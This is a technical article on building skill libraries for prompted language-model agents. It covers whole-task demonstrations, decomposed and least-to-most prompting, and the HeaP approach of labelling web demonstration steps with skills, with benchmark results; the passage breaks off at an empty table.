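# Skill libraries for prompted language-model agents: building reusable sub-skill examples from whole-task demonstrations

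## How agents use worked examples, and the limits of whole-task demonstrations

A skill library is a stored collection of short, reusable pieces of know-how for a language-model agent. A language model is a program that continues text. It becomes an agent when software sends it a description of the current situation (an observation) in an environment, such as a game or a web browser, and carries out the action it writes in reply. Developers can change an agent's behaviour by training the model further, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or by improving its prompt (the text it receives before it answers). Skill libraries improve the prompt and leave the weights unchanged.

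The simplest way to guide an agent is to include a solved task in its prompt. A trajectory is the record of observations and actions from one attempt, and a demonstration is a trajectory that shows how to do a whole task. An exemplar is any worked example in a prompt, whole or partial. Demonstrations take up a lot of room in the prompt and rarely match the next task. A skill library therefore stores shorter segments of them, links each to a subgoal (an intermediate state such as "the apple is hot"), and gives the agent only the ones it needs.

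### The agent loop

Much of the work on prompted agents starts from a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built in *ReAct* around a frozen Google model, PaLM-540B. At step t the model receives the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains every observation and action so far. It writes the next action, the environment returns a new observation, and both join the context for the next step. The model may also write a thought, a line of free text that changes nothing in the environment but stays in the context, so later actions can draw on it. In a typical thought, the model splits the goal into parts, notes which part is finished, or guesses where an object might be.

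One of the trajectories in their prompts comes from ALFWorld, a text-based household game. It opens with a list of places in a kitchen, including thirteen cabinets and a toaster, and the task of putting a clean lettuce on the dining table. The first thought lays out a plan (find a lettuce, clean it at the sink, put it on the table), and the second ranks the likely places, with the fridge first. The agent goes to the fridge and opens it, but finds only a cup, an egg and two potatoes. It goes to the dining table, takes a lettuce from there, goes to the sink, cleans the lettuce, returns to the table and puts it down. The trajectory has eight actions and five thoughts. Going to the fridge was a reasonable guess in that kitchen, but that step is no use in a different one.

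Each prompt held two such trajectories, both of the same task type as the game the agent had to play. On 134 unseen games, the agent solved 71% with the best of six prompts and 57% on average. With the thoughts removed from the same trajectories, it solved 45% at best. BUTLER, an earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each task type, solved 37%.

Picking up a task from text in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. Ding, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *SkillGen*, use a Bayesian account of it. The model treats the prompt C as evidence about which task φ it faces, and predicts an output y for an input x by averaging over the possible tasks:

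p(y | x, C) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | C) dφ

A good example raises p(φ | C), the probability of task φ given the prompt C, for the right task, but an example of a different task can likewise raise it for the wrong one.

### Where researchers test agents

Five environments recur in tests of skill libraries. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) has six types of household task, with 3,553 training games and 134 test games in unseen rooms. In most tasks, the agent finds an object, sometimes heats, cools or cleans it, and puts it somewhere. In *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), the agent does elementary-school experiments, such as wiring a fork into a circuit to find out whether it conducts, in a text world of ten locations. It has 30 tasks with 7,200 variations in total and gives partial credit for subgoals. Both environments are still used, for example in *Towards a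 Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026).

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) is a grid of rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors, where the agent follows instructions in a small artificial subset of English. The other two environments are for web tasks. MiniWoB++, from *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018), consists of tiny synthetic pages with checkboxes, forms or an email inbox, and varies their layout and wording. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is far closer to the real web. It has working copies of a shop, a forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and a content-management system, with 812 tasks written from 241 templates.

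Researchers usually report a success rate, the share of tasks the agent solves completely. Some add a progress rate, the average share of a task's subgoals that it reaches.

### The length argument

The first problem with pasting whole demonstrations into a prompt is their length. Sodhi, Branavan and McDonald (2023), in *HeaP*, a system that labels the steps of web demonstrations with skills, calculate that N demonstrations of T steps, with X tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, take up N × T × X tokens. On the web, X is large because each observation is a whole page.

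In a hypothetical case with modest figures, a prompt contains six demonstrations of ten steps each, and each step includes a 2,000-token page. The demonstrations take up 6 × 10 × 2,000 = 120,000 tokens. Because the agent needs the prompt at every step, a new ten-step task uses 1.2 million input tokens, not counting the agent's own growing history. If the current step needed only two examples of three steps each, they would take up 2 × 3 × 2,000 = 12,000 tokens, a tenth as many.

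The raw content of the live airline sites that Sodhi and colleagues tried was about a hundred times the size of their simulated pages. Developers can shrink X. For example, Zhou and colleagues let agents work from an accessibility tree, a compact outline of a page's links, buttons and text, with an option to limit it to the visible part of the page. These methods don't reduce N or T.

ReAct prompting uses many input tokens even in ALFWorld, where observations are only a line or two long, because the prompt is sent again after each action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) reports about 14 million input tokens and 150,000 output tokens for 134 games, or over 100,000 input tokens per game. A prompt with six demonstrations, one for each task type, was too long for GPT-3.5-Instruct. Yao and colleagues had warned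 that complex tasks need more demonstrations, which can easily exceed the input limit.

Nottingham, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Skill Set Optimization*, compared full trajectories with skills drawn from the same thirty trajectories. They gave one agent the three best trajectories in full and a second agent three skills at each step. The agent given full trajectories had a context five times as long on average, and it did worse.

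### The coverage argument

Even if tokens were free, a developer would still have to find demonstrations that resemble future tasks, and the number of possible tasks grows very quickly with the number of kinds of step. Suppose there are eight kinds of step and every task is a sequence of four. That gives 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences. Most would make no sense, since an agent cannot, for example, put down an object it has not picked up. But if only one in ten made sense, demonstrating each once would still take about 400 whole-task demonstrations, while providing two exemplars for each kind of step would take 16. Adding a ninth kind of step raises the number of sequences to 9⁴ = 6,561 and the number of exemplars to 18.

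BabyAI's language allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ different instructions, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues wrote a bot that breaks all of them down into six kinds of subgoal: open a door, close it, pick up, drop, go next to something, and explore. They also programmed how the subgoals combine. Exploring, for example, can require opening a locked door, which requires finding a key, which requires more exploring. The six skills are enough only if something puts them in the right order. In a skill library, this is often done by a planner, a model call that decides which skills to use and when.

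Web tasks also vary by site. Sodhi and colleagues point out that booking a flight on JetBlue differs from booking it on United, even though both are done by filling in text boxes and choosing dates.

These counts would matter little if a model could solve a task from a demonstration of a slightly different one. Verma and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, where the six task types share up to 80% of their actions. They kept ReAct's prompts and changed which task types the exemplars came from. The table gives success rates in percent.

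| Model | Both exemplars match the task type | One of two matches | Neither matches | Six exemplars, one per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 17.9 | 5.2 | too long |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 16.6 | 0 | 23.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 60 | 6.6 | 50 |

Without a matching exemplar, every model failed almost completely. One match was enough for two of the four models. The three models that could take six exemplars did about as well with six as with two good ones, so including a match seems to matter more than leaving out other material.

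Two further trials with GPT-3.5-Instruct are more relevant to skills. When the exemplars showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two, the success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When the exemplars showed heating, which includes placing an object in the microwave, and the task was only to place something, the success rate fell from 18% to 0%. The prompt contained the steps the model needed, inside a longer demonstration, but the model did not use them.

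Verma and colleagues did not try cut-down exemplars, so their result shows that whole demonstrations fail when they don't match the task, but not whether pieces of them would have worked. They also ran GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on only 60 games each. GPT-4's 23.3% with matching exemplars is far below the 57% that PaLM averaged in the original work, which suggests that the prompts suited some models badly. The models they tested date from 2023 and early 2024, and a current one may do better.

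The same experiments cast doubt on how much the thoughts contribute. Gathering all the thoughts into one block at the start raised the scores of all three GPT models, with GPT-3.5-Instruct rising from 44.7% to 61.9%. Replacing the thoughts with a stock phrase that gave no information about the task made little difference to the two GPT-3.5 models, raised GPT-4's score, and lowered Claude 3 Opus's from 56.6% to 30%. It is therefore safer for someone building a library to work first on matching examples to the task, and then on the wording of the thoughts.

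### Do longer context windows settle the matter?

A context window is the most text a model can take in at once. Windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens to over a million, according to *The First Drop of Ink* (2026). *You don't need long context* (2026) uses "long" only for contexts of roughly 256,000 tokens or more. The 120,000-token prompt above, thirty times the size of the old windows, now fits comfortably, as do most tasks of this size. But demonstrating all 400 sensible sequences in the illustration, at 20,000 tokens each, would take 8 million tokens, which is still too many.

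The prompt also still costs money at every step, because the agent sends it each time. Providers can reduce this cost, but not eliminate it, by reusing their computation for an unchanged opening of a prompt.

The extra text can also make the model perform worse. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. All three researchers work at Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so has an interest in short prompts, but others have found losses too. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before hard maths and science problems and found that the added context shortened the models' reasoning.

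Long contexts may hurt performance because they contain distracting text, rather than because of length itself. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports 126,473 retrieval trials on five small open models, in which text resembling what the model was looking for caused the loss in performance. The share of the model's attention that stayed on the relevant passage explained 35 to 58% of the variance in that loss, while the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8%. Similarly, *The First Drop of Ink* found that filling the first tenth of the context with hard distractors, passages that look relevant but do not help, caused a steep drop in performance, and adding more made it only slightly worse.

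If that holds for large models, whole demonstrations could hurt their performance, because they contain many details that resemble the current task but don't apply to it. A prompt with six ALFWorld trajectories, for example, contains several fridges and dining tables whose contents are wrong for the agent's current kitchen. This is an inference, because the experiments tested retrieval and reasoning problems, not demonstrations for agents, and the success of the six-exemplar prompts in the table counts somewhat against it. *GenericAgent* (2026) argues more generally that even an unlimited context window would leave a tension between giving a model everything it might need and keeping out what distracts it. A larger window also doesn't help when nobody has recorded a demonstration that matches the task.

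To build a skill library, the developer divides the task among prompts, cuts the demonstrations into segments, labels each segment with a skill, then writes an entry for each skill and checks that it works. During a new task, the system has to choose the right skill and detect when that skill has finished. Finally, the developer tests the library on tasks that were not used to build it.

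## Splitting a task across several prompts with decomposed prompting

The idea of giving each part of a task its own prompt comes from research on question answering. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) addresses a weakness in chain-of-thought prompting, where each exemplar spells out the reasoning between a question and its answer. A single chain-of-thought prompt has to show both how to break a problem up and how to carry out every step, and GPT-3 often failed to learn the harder steps from a few examples of the whole task. Khot and colleagues used separate prompts for breaking up the problem and for carrying out the steps.

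### The decomposer and its handlers

One prompt, the decomposer, has exemplars that show how to break a problem into sub-questions and where to send each one. A handler answers one kind of sub-question. For a query Q, the decomposer builds up what Khot and colleagues call a prompting program:

P = ((f₁, Q₁, A₁), (f₂, Q₂, A₂), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ))

Here fᵢ is the name of a handler, Qᵢ is the sub-question it receives, and Aᵢ is its answer. The last answer, Aₖ, is the answer to Q.

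The model writes this program one step at a time. The controller, which is ordinary code, calls the decomposer to get f₁ and Q₁, sends Q₁ to the handler for f₁, adds its answer A₁ to the decomposer's prompt, and calls the decomposer again. Later sub-questions can therefore depend on earlier answers. When the decomposer writes an end marker, the controller returns the last answer. The loop resembles ReAct's, with handlers in place of the environment.

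Each exemplar in the decomposer's prompt is a complete program for some other query. The handlers have their own exemplars, which Khot and colleagues wrote without reference to the larger task. A handler can be a prompt, another decomposer with its own handlers, or ordinary code such as a search engine. The decomposer calls each handler by name only, so a developer can replace one without changing anything else.

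### One question, call by call

One of their tasks is to take the letter at a given position in each word of a name and join the letters. The model they used, text-davinci-002, was poor at finding, say, the third letter of a word, so they gave that sub-task a decomposer of its own. One test question asked for the letters at position 3 in "Nancy Samina Abbas Caudhari Bano", with spaces between them. The system got it wrong, and its program came out like this:

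| Handler | Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| split | What are the words in "Nancy Samina Abbas Caudhari Bano"? | Nancy, Samina, Abbas, Caudhari, Bano |
| str_position, once per word | What is the letter at position 3 in each word of answer 1? | c, m, b, u, n |
| merge | Concatenate answer 2 using a space | c m b u n |

The controller turns the middle row into five questions, one for each word. For "Nancy", the str_position decomposer first calls the split handler, which returns the letters and their positions as (N, 1), (a, 2), (n, 3), (c, 4), (y, 5). It then calls a small handler, arr_position, to find the letter at position 3. The correct letter is "n", but the model returned "c", and this error carried through to the final answer.

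Counting the calls that produce end markers, each word takes five model calls and the top level takes six, so a five-word name takes 31. One wrong call was enough to spoil the result, but the developer can see which call was wrong and add exemplars to arr_position without changing the other four prompts. In another failure, the merge handler left out the spaces, which needs a different but equally local repair. All the errors that Khot and colleagues found on this task came from handlers rather than the decomposer.

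### What the experiments found

The exemplars for the letter task covered the first, fourth and last positions in three-word names, while the test questions asked for the letter in position 3 in names of up to five words. Decomposed Prompting's accuracy stayed close to 100% as the names grew longer, while chain-of-thought accuracy dropped noticeably. Khot and colleagues also wrote the same steps, including the letter positions, into a single chain-of-thought prompt. That prompt did worse than the separate ones and made the same kinds of error more often, so the better procedure doesn't explain the whole gain. The separate prompts had 21 exemplars in total, against three in the single prompt, which may explain some of the gain.

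The list-reversal experiment used a weaker model, davinci-001. The decomposer splits the list in half, calls itself on each half, and joins the reversed halves in the opposite order. It stops splitting at three words, a length at which chain-of-thought prompting is accurate. With exemplars of three to five words, plain chain-of-thought prompting did not generalise to longer lists, while the recursive version did far better on lists of up to ten words. A single prompt that spelled out the whole recursion also failed, because it became too long and convoluted.

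The test most relevant to the length argument for skill libraries used CommaQA-E, a set of questions about invented films, people and awards, such as which awards went to films produced by people born in 1910. The model could take in only 2,049 tokens, so Khot and colleagues shortened the passages until a chain-of-thought prompt could hold at least four whole examples. Each handler's prompt had room for eight question-and-answer examples for its sub-task. Decomposed Prompting scored higher than chain-of-thought prompting throughout, and replacing one general question-answering handler with three specialised ones raised the score slightly further.

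On multi-step questions over Wikipedia paragraphs, the main handler combined a search engine with a prompt that read the results. For a question asking which country the manufacturer of the roller coaster Lost Gravity is from, the system first looked up the manufacturer (Mack Rides) and then that company's country (Germany). The baseline searched once, using the whole question. In tests of two models on 300 questions from each of three datasets, splitting the question scored higher than the baseline in five of the six combinations and roughly the same in the sixth. Khot and colleagues used a GPT-3-sized model as the decomposer even when a smaller model answered the questions, because smaller models could not reliably write the structured output.

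A much simpler change, using a second prompt to extract the final answer from a chain of thought, also brought large gains. Accuracy rose from 78% to 95% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 36% to 50.6% on another, GSM8K. The baseline had searched for a fixed phrase before the answer, which failed whenever the model worded it differently. The gains therefore came from more reliable answer extraction, with no improvement in the reasoning itself.

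### Least-to-most prompting and Skills-in-Context

Earlier in the same year, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, split problems into a fixed chain of sub-problems. In the first prompt, the model lists all the sub-problems at once, from easy to hard, ending with the original problem. It then solves them in that order, and each answer stays in the prompt for the next one. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", the model first solves "think, machine", gets "ke", then adds "g".

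On lists of twelve words, this method scored 74%, compared with 31.8% for chain-of-thought prompting. Giving the chain-of-thought prompt eight exemplars instead of two raised its score only to 38.4%, which suggests the number of exemplars is not the main reason splitting helps. On SCAN, where the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions longer than those in its exemplars, this method scored 99.7% and chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.2%.

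The difference was much smaller on GSM8K's word problems, 62.39% against 60.87%. Zhou and colleagues found that once a person wrote the decomposition, the model could solve almost every problem it had previously failed, so the hard part was finding the right sub-problems. They also found that decomposition prompts don't carry over well from one domain to another.

Least-to-most prompting solves sub-questions in a single chain with one solving prompt, whereas Decomposed Prompting can branch, call itself and send each sub-question to a different handler. Other tasks can reuse these handlers, so they form a library. However, each handler receives only its own sub-question, while least-to-most prompting keeps the earlier questions and answers in the prompt at every step.

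In *Skills-in-Context*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023) use one prompt instead of several. The prompt begins with a short list of skills, each with an instruction and a small example. It then gives about two worked problems, with each step labelled with the skill it uses, followed by the new problem. They argue that errors have less chance to spread between stages because the model solves the problem in one call. They compared the methods on CommaQA-E, including questions that combine the facts in ways the examples in the prompt did not show. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

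| Method | Exemplars | text-davinci-003, ordinary questions | text-davinci-003, new combinations | ChatGPT, ordinary questions | ChatGPT, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 4 | 44.0 | 38.2 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| Decomposed Prompting | 12 | 58.0 | 66.6 | 64.0 | 73.5 |
| Skills-in-Context | 2 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 70.0 | 80.8 |

Chen and colleagues were testing their own method, but the table shows that skills can help without separate prompts. Both skill-based methods did better on new combinations than on ordinary questions, while chain-of-thought prompting did worse.

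They also removed parts of their prompt to see which ones mattered. On a number puzzle, the full prompt scored 98%. It scored 94% without the list of skills and 82% without the skill names in the worked steps, while chain-of-thought prompting scored 72%. Showing where each skill fits into a solution therefore helped more than describing the skills.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve open models on prompts that mixed single-skill and combined examples. In one task, a star before two words means "replace each with its opposite", a hash after them means "swap them", and the test is to do both. More combined examples raised accuracy, but more single-skill examples lowered it. For Llama-13B, going from 2 to 30 examples of each skill lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on average. The models often applied only one of the two skills, and were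 more likely to do so when the prompt contained more examples of that skill. Accuracy improved when the single-skill examples were written as combined solutions with the missing steps marked.

These tests used arbitrary symbols and randomly ordered examples, which made them harder than a prompt with named skills in a sensible order. Even so, a developer who puts many skill exemplars in one prompt should show which step each belongs to, or keep the skills in separate prompts. Chen and colleagues also expect their method to be hard to scale to domains that need many varied skills.

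### When splitting hurts

Each extra call adds a chance of error. If each of the 31 calls in the letter example were independently right 99% of the time, the whole task would be right only 73% of the time. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Examination on the Effectiveness of Divide-and-Conquer Prompting in Large Language Models* that least-to-most and Decomposed Prompting are prone to this problem because they solve subtasks in sequence and carry early mistakes forward. These researchers favor splitting a task into independent parts, such as checking each sentence of a summary against the article separately. Agents can seldom do this because most subgoals depend on earlier ones.

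Small steps are also easier to check. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs one at a time. With twenty disks the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each model call made one move, and the system sampled answers for that move until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single sample is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

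pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a p = 0.99 chance of being correct, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of completing all the moves without an error, and a lead of four about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues completed a task of more than a million steps with no errors, using fairly small models. The method requires the correct answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step, and someone must define the steps beforehand. They leave open how to find a good division of the task.

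Voting doesn't help when a call lacks the information it needs. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed chains of three or four calls on maths problems with 21 open-weight models. In the worst case, gemma-3-12B solved 15% of problems when each call after the first received only the previous call's output, and 55.5% when those calls also received the original problem. A single call with the whole problem solved 79.5%. Adding a similar amount of text with the problem's words blanked out recovered no accuracy, so the missing content caused the loss. Newer models lost accuracy too, up to 37 points for gemma-4-12B.

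The remedies take little effort. In a three-call chain, gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points when the first call was asked to list the quantities in the problem, but only 7 when it was also asked for every relationship between them. If only one call can receive the original problem again, it should be the call right after the one that drops information. In a chain that lost information at only one hand-over, all seven models tested did better with this placement than when the call before the loss received the problem.

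Bu and colleagues cite Decomposed Prompting as a design that gives handlers only a sub-question. But its decomposer keeps the original question and all the answers so far, so Decomposed Prompting should lose less than their chains did. They also warn that the loss may be a different size in planning or tool use than in maths, and it was smaller in the one other task they could measure cleanly.

Splitting also helps less as models improve. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, asked nine models 1,433 multi-step factual questions without a search engine. They checked every decomposition by hand, which rules out bad plans as a cause of failure. On Bamboogle, one of the six question sets, making a separate call for each sub-question raised Qwen2.5-72B from 31.7% to 61%, but GPT-5.1 only from 84.6% to 87%. Averaged over all six sets, GPT-5.1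 lost 3.7 points with separate calls. It gained 0.3 points when it received the same sub-questions in a single call, so the loss came from separating the calls rather than from the plan. These questions mostly test what a model remembers, which splitting a task cannot improve, and newer models than GPT-5.1 are now in use. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) recommends that developers keep different versions of a prompt library for stronger and weaker models, because structure can interfere with a strong model's own reasoning.

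Splitting a task also uses more tokens. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, compared five ways of dividing tasks with GPT-4o-mini. On a creative-writing task built on trivia, planning first and then making a separate call for each step scored 62.5, against 49.6 for chain-of-thought prompting in one call, but it used ten times as many tokens as the single-call method that used the most. On coding problems it scored 82.5, against 86.2 for chain-of-thought prompting.

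Handlers written as code avoid some of these problems. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) tested this in a 3D editor where users ask for changes in plain English. Ordinary code worked out which objects a request referred to and, unless the request was ambiguous, which operation it needed. Overall accuracy on 88 test cases rose from 27% to 85% for a model with half a billion parameters, and from 89% to 90% for Claude Fable 5.1. Code made model size nearly irrelevant for those sub-tasks, but it also limited accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 picked the right operation every time on its own, but with the code, it and every other model did so 86% of the time. The approach also requires objects that someone has already named. This is one person's test in one program, but it suggests using code for weak models or for sub-tasks where the rules are complete.

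### What carries over to agents

Three advantages of Decomposed Prompting apply to a skill library. Tasks can share handlers, just as the letter task used the same split prompt for words and for letters. In ALFWorld, all six task types could use one skill for finding an object. Each skill can also have more exemplars than a whole-task prompt has room for. And when a skill fails, the developer can find it in the log, then repair and test it alone.

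Other features of the method don't carry over to agents. A letter handler works like a function, with everything it needs in the sub-question, whereas an agent's skill starts from whatever state the previous skill left behind. If the exemplars for cooling a tomato all begin with the tomato in the agent's hand, they won't match the situation of an agent that has put it down on the way. The skill's prompt therefore needs the current observation and usually some history. The findings of Bu and colleagues suggest also including the overall goal, which is a single sentence in ALFWorld.

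An agent's mistakes can also have lasting effects. Khot and colleagues could ask a handler the same question again and use only more tokens, while an agent that has submitted a web form may be unable to undo it. Voting can still work if the system compares several proposed actions and carries out only the winner. But an agent often has several reasonable next actions, such as opening either of two cabinets, and these can split the vote even when none of them is wrong.

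A handler in Decomposed Prompting finishes when it returns its answer. An agent's skill may take ten or more actions, so the system must determine when the skill has succeeded or failed and when the planner should take over again. Agents that pair a planner with skills do this in different ways.

Khot and colleagues chose the sub-tasks and wrote the exemplars for each by hand. The divisions were easy to see in tasks such as reversing a list. Zhou and colleagues' results on word problems show how much harder the method is to use when the divisions are not obvious. A developer building a skill library usually starts from recordings of whole tasks that don't mark where one subgoal ends and the next begins.

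## Labelling demonstration steps with a known list of skills

Splitting demonstrations into skills is easiest when the builder can name the skills in advance. On an airline's booking page, for example, almost everything a customer does is fill in a text box, choose a date or click a button. The builder then labels each recorded step with its skill and sorts the labelled steps into prompts. In HeaP, Sodhi and colleagues had a language model do most of this labelling, which they call autolabelling.

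### Recording a demonstration as text

A person carries out an assigned task, such as booking a flight, in an ordinary browser. A plugin records every click and all typing, along with the page's document object model (DOM), the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page. Saving the page matters because sites change, as the live airline pages did while Sodhi and colleagues were still working on their project.

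A program then reduces each page to a list of elements that a user can act on, such as links, buttons and input boxes. The text that describes a button is often deeper in the tree than the button, so the program copies it up to the button. For example, one line for JetBlue's site is a button with the id 18, the title "Travelers" and the text "1 Adult". Actions become either CLICK with an id or TYPE with an id and some text.

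The finished demonstration has the form (φ, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T), where φ is the task, sₜ is the page at step t and aₜ is the action. Each action has to be read with its page because element ids are valid for only one page state. In the booking below, id 24 is a suggested city at one step and the empty destination box at the next.

### Marking each step

The labelling prompt contains a short instruction, the list of allowed labels and a few steps that a person labelled by hand. For each new step, the model receives the task, the page, the action and the previous step's label, and writes one label. A label consists of a skill πₜ and its arguments ψₜ, such as the name of a text box and the text to type in it.

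For the airline sites, the allowed labels were FILL_TEXT, CHOOSE_DATE and CLICK. The hand-labelled examples were the seven steps of one JetBlue booking:

| Step | Action | Element | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TYPE 21 Boston | "From" box | FILL_TEXT From "Boston" |
| 2 | CLICK 24 | "Boston" in the suggestions | FILL_TEXT From "Boston" |
| 3 | TYPE 24 Chicago | "To" box | FILL_TEXT To "Chicago" |
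| 4 | CLICK 25 | "Chicago" in the suggestions | FILL_TEXT To "Chicago" |
| 5 | TYPE 26 12/01/2023 | "Depart" box | CHOOSE_DATE Depart 12/01/2023 |
| 6 | TYPE 28 12/12/2023 | "Return" box | CHOOSE_DATE Return 12/12/2023 |
| 7 | CLICK 110 | "Search flights" button | CLICK Search flights |

Each label depends on the step's purpose, so the clicks in steps 2 and 7 have different labels. Steps 5 and 6 are harder to label. The prompt describes CHOOSE_DATE as choosing from a grid of dates, but this user typed the dates into boxes, which fits the description of FILL_TEXT better. Written definitions will always leave some steps ambiguous like this, and a hand-labelled example is an easy way to show which label to use.

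The arguments also help show where one use of a skill ends and the next begins. Steps 1 to 4 are all FILL_TEXT, and only the change from "From" to "To" shows that the user filled two boxes. The arguments don't show the boundary if a user does exactly the same thing twice in a row, such as adding two of the same item to a basket. To handle that, a builder can have the model also mark whether each step starts a new use of the skill.

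Sodhi and colleagues chose the hand-labelled examples to cover the skills, because the model can then label tasks that are not in its prompt. On their mock airline site, they labelled one flight search by hand, and the model could then label a booking cancellation, which involves typing a booking reference, clicking, and typing the reference again to confirm. For MiniWoB++, they used two demonstrations, a flight booking and a search-engine task. These covered four of the six skills in the finished library, leaving out ticking checkboxes and handling email. They scored the finished agent but not the labels, so their results don't show how often the labelling model was wrong.

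### The labelling objective and its shortcut

Ideally, the model would choose the most probable sequence of labels for the whole demonstration:

argmax over π₁…π_T, ψ₁…ψ_T of log P(π₁, ψ₁, …, π_T, ψ_T | s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T)

That requires every page to be in the prompt at once, which was more than their model could take in. They settled for one decision per step:

argmax over πₜ of P(πₜ | πₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ)

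The formula leaves out the task φ and the arguments ψₜ, but the prompt includes the task and the model writes the arguments too.

The shortcut labels each step without using later ones, so steps at the boundary between two skills are hard to label. For example, if a GitLab task involves both searching the existing issues and opening a new one, a click on the "Issues" tab could begin either skill, and only the next action shows which. A wrong label can also cause errors in later labels, because each label is an input to the next decision.

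A cleverer search wouldn't solve this. The builder could multiply the step-by-step probabilities and look for the label sequence with the highest product, which would repair some of the errors that come from deciding one step at a time. But later pages would still not count as evidence about earlier labels. Each factor is a probability distribution over the labels for its own step, so the total probability of an earlier label stays the same whatever happens afterwards. The model needs to have the later steps in its prompt. The cheapest version adds just the next one:

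argmax over πₜ of P(πₜ | πₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

Most builders can now fit the whole demonstration in one prompt when labelling its steps. Ten steps with a 2,000-token page each come to 20,000 tokens, which fits easily in a current context window. *SkillFM* (2026) puts a whole successful ALFWorld trajectory into one prompt, but it does so to write a single skill, not to label the steps.

One call can also use fewer input tokens. If the hand-labelled examples take up 3,000 tokens and each of ten steps takes up 2,000, ten separate calls use 10 × (3,000 + 2,000) = 50,000 input tokens, while a single call uses 3,000 + 20,000 = 23,000. The shortcut is still useful for recordings with hundreds of steps or very large pages.

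### Two kinds of exemplar from one labelled set

The labelled demonstrations supply exemplars for both the planner and the skills. In a planner exemplar, the input is the task and the first page, and the output is the list of skills to use. Consecutive steps with the same label count as one entry, so the seven steps of the JetBlue booking become five entries: two text boxes, two dates and one click.

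Some planner exemplars should start partway through a task, because HeaP calls the planner again each time a plan runs out. One MiniWoB++ exemplar begins on a page of search results, where the right plan is to click the button for the shortest flight.

To collect exemplars for a skill, a program searches all the labelled demonstrations for steps with that skill's name. Each step becomes one exemplar, with the instruction ψₜ, the page sₜ and the most recent actions as input and the action aₜ as output. Every demonstration in which someone fills a text box therefore adds to the exemplars for FILL_TEXT, whatever the task. HeaP's library for MiniWoB++ had 21 exemplars from six tasks, 3 for the planner and 18 for the six skills.

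A recording has no step that marks a skill as finished, so the prompts for filling text and choosing dates each include an exemplar whose output is DONE. In the date prompt, this exemplar shows the same page as the first one, with the same date box and Submit button. Their inputs differ only in the history of actions since the skill began. The first exemplar has no earlier actions, so the correct output is to click the date box, while the DONE exemplar has three earlier clicks.

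A misplaced boundary between skills puts a step in the wrong prompt, and it also changes where each skill's history starts and when the skill stops.

### Adding reasoning to the exemplars

Sodhi and colleagues found that the model often made mistakes when it went straight from a page to an action, so they added a few short sentences of reasoning in between. To generate this reasoning, they use a separate prompt containing the page, the earlier actions and the demonstrator's action, and have the model explain why that action made sense.

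In the two worked examples in that prompt, the stated goal is a single skill, such as choosing a departure date, instead of the whole booking. This keeps the reasoning within the skill. In the exemplars for choosing a date, the calendar is on December and the target is in November, so the reasoning concludes that the next click should be on "Prev". This reasoning contains a general rule that a click on element 10 alone would not show.

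The model explains actions that someone has already taken, so it will probably give plausible reasons for wrong ones too. Mistaken steps are worth removing from the demonstrations before the model explains them.

Sodhi and colleagues compared HeaP with and without the reasoning, using text-davinci-003, a 2022 model. The version with reasoning did at least as well on every task. The gains were largest for booking a flight and using a search engine, which took the most steps, and there were none for simple clicking tasks.

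Results elsewhere are more mixed. *StateAct* (2024), which presents a prompting method for agents, compares five open models on 135 ALFWorld games. Adding thoughts raised the average success rate from 51% to 58%, but while Gemma 2 27B improved from 41% to 71%, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 31% to 10%. Thoughts also raised the average in a simulated web shop (19% to 26%) but lowered it in a crafting game (27% to 23%).

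Repeating the goal at every step, without any thoughts, raised the ALFWorld average to 63%. A builder could first put the goal in every exemplar, then test whether reasoning helps their model.

### Cutting up a household task

The same procedure works for ALFWorld. One of the trajectories in *StateAct*'s prompts is for the task "put a hot apple in fridge". With three skills (take, heat and place), its eight steps divide like this:

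| Step | Latest observation | Holding | Action | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
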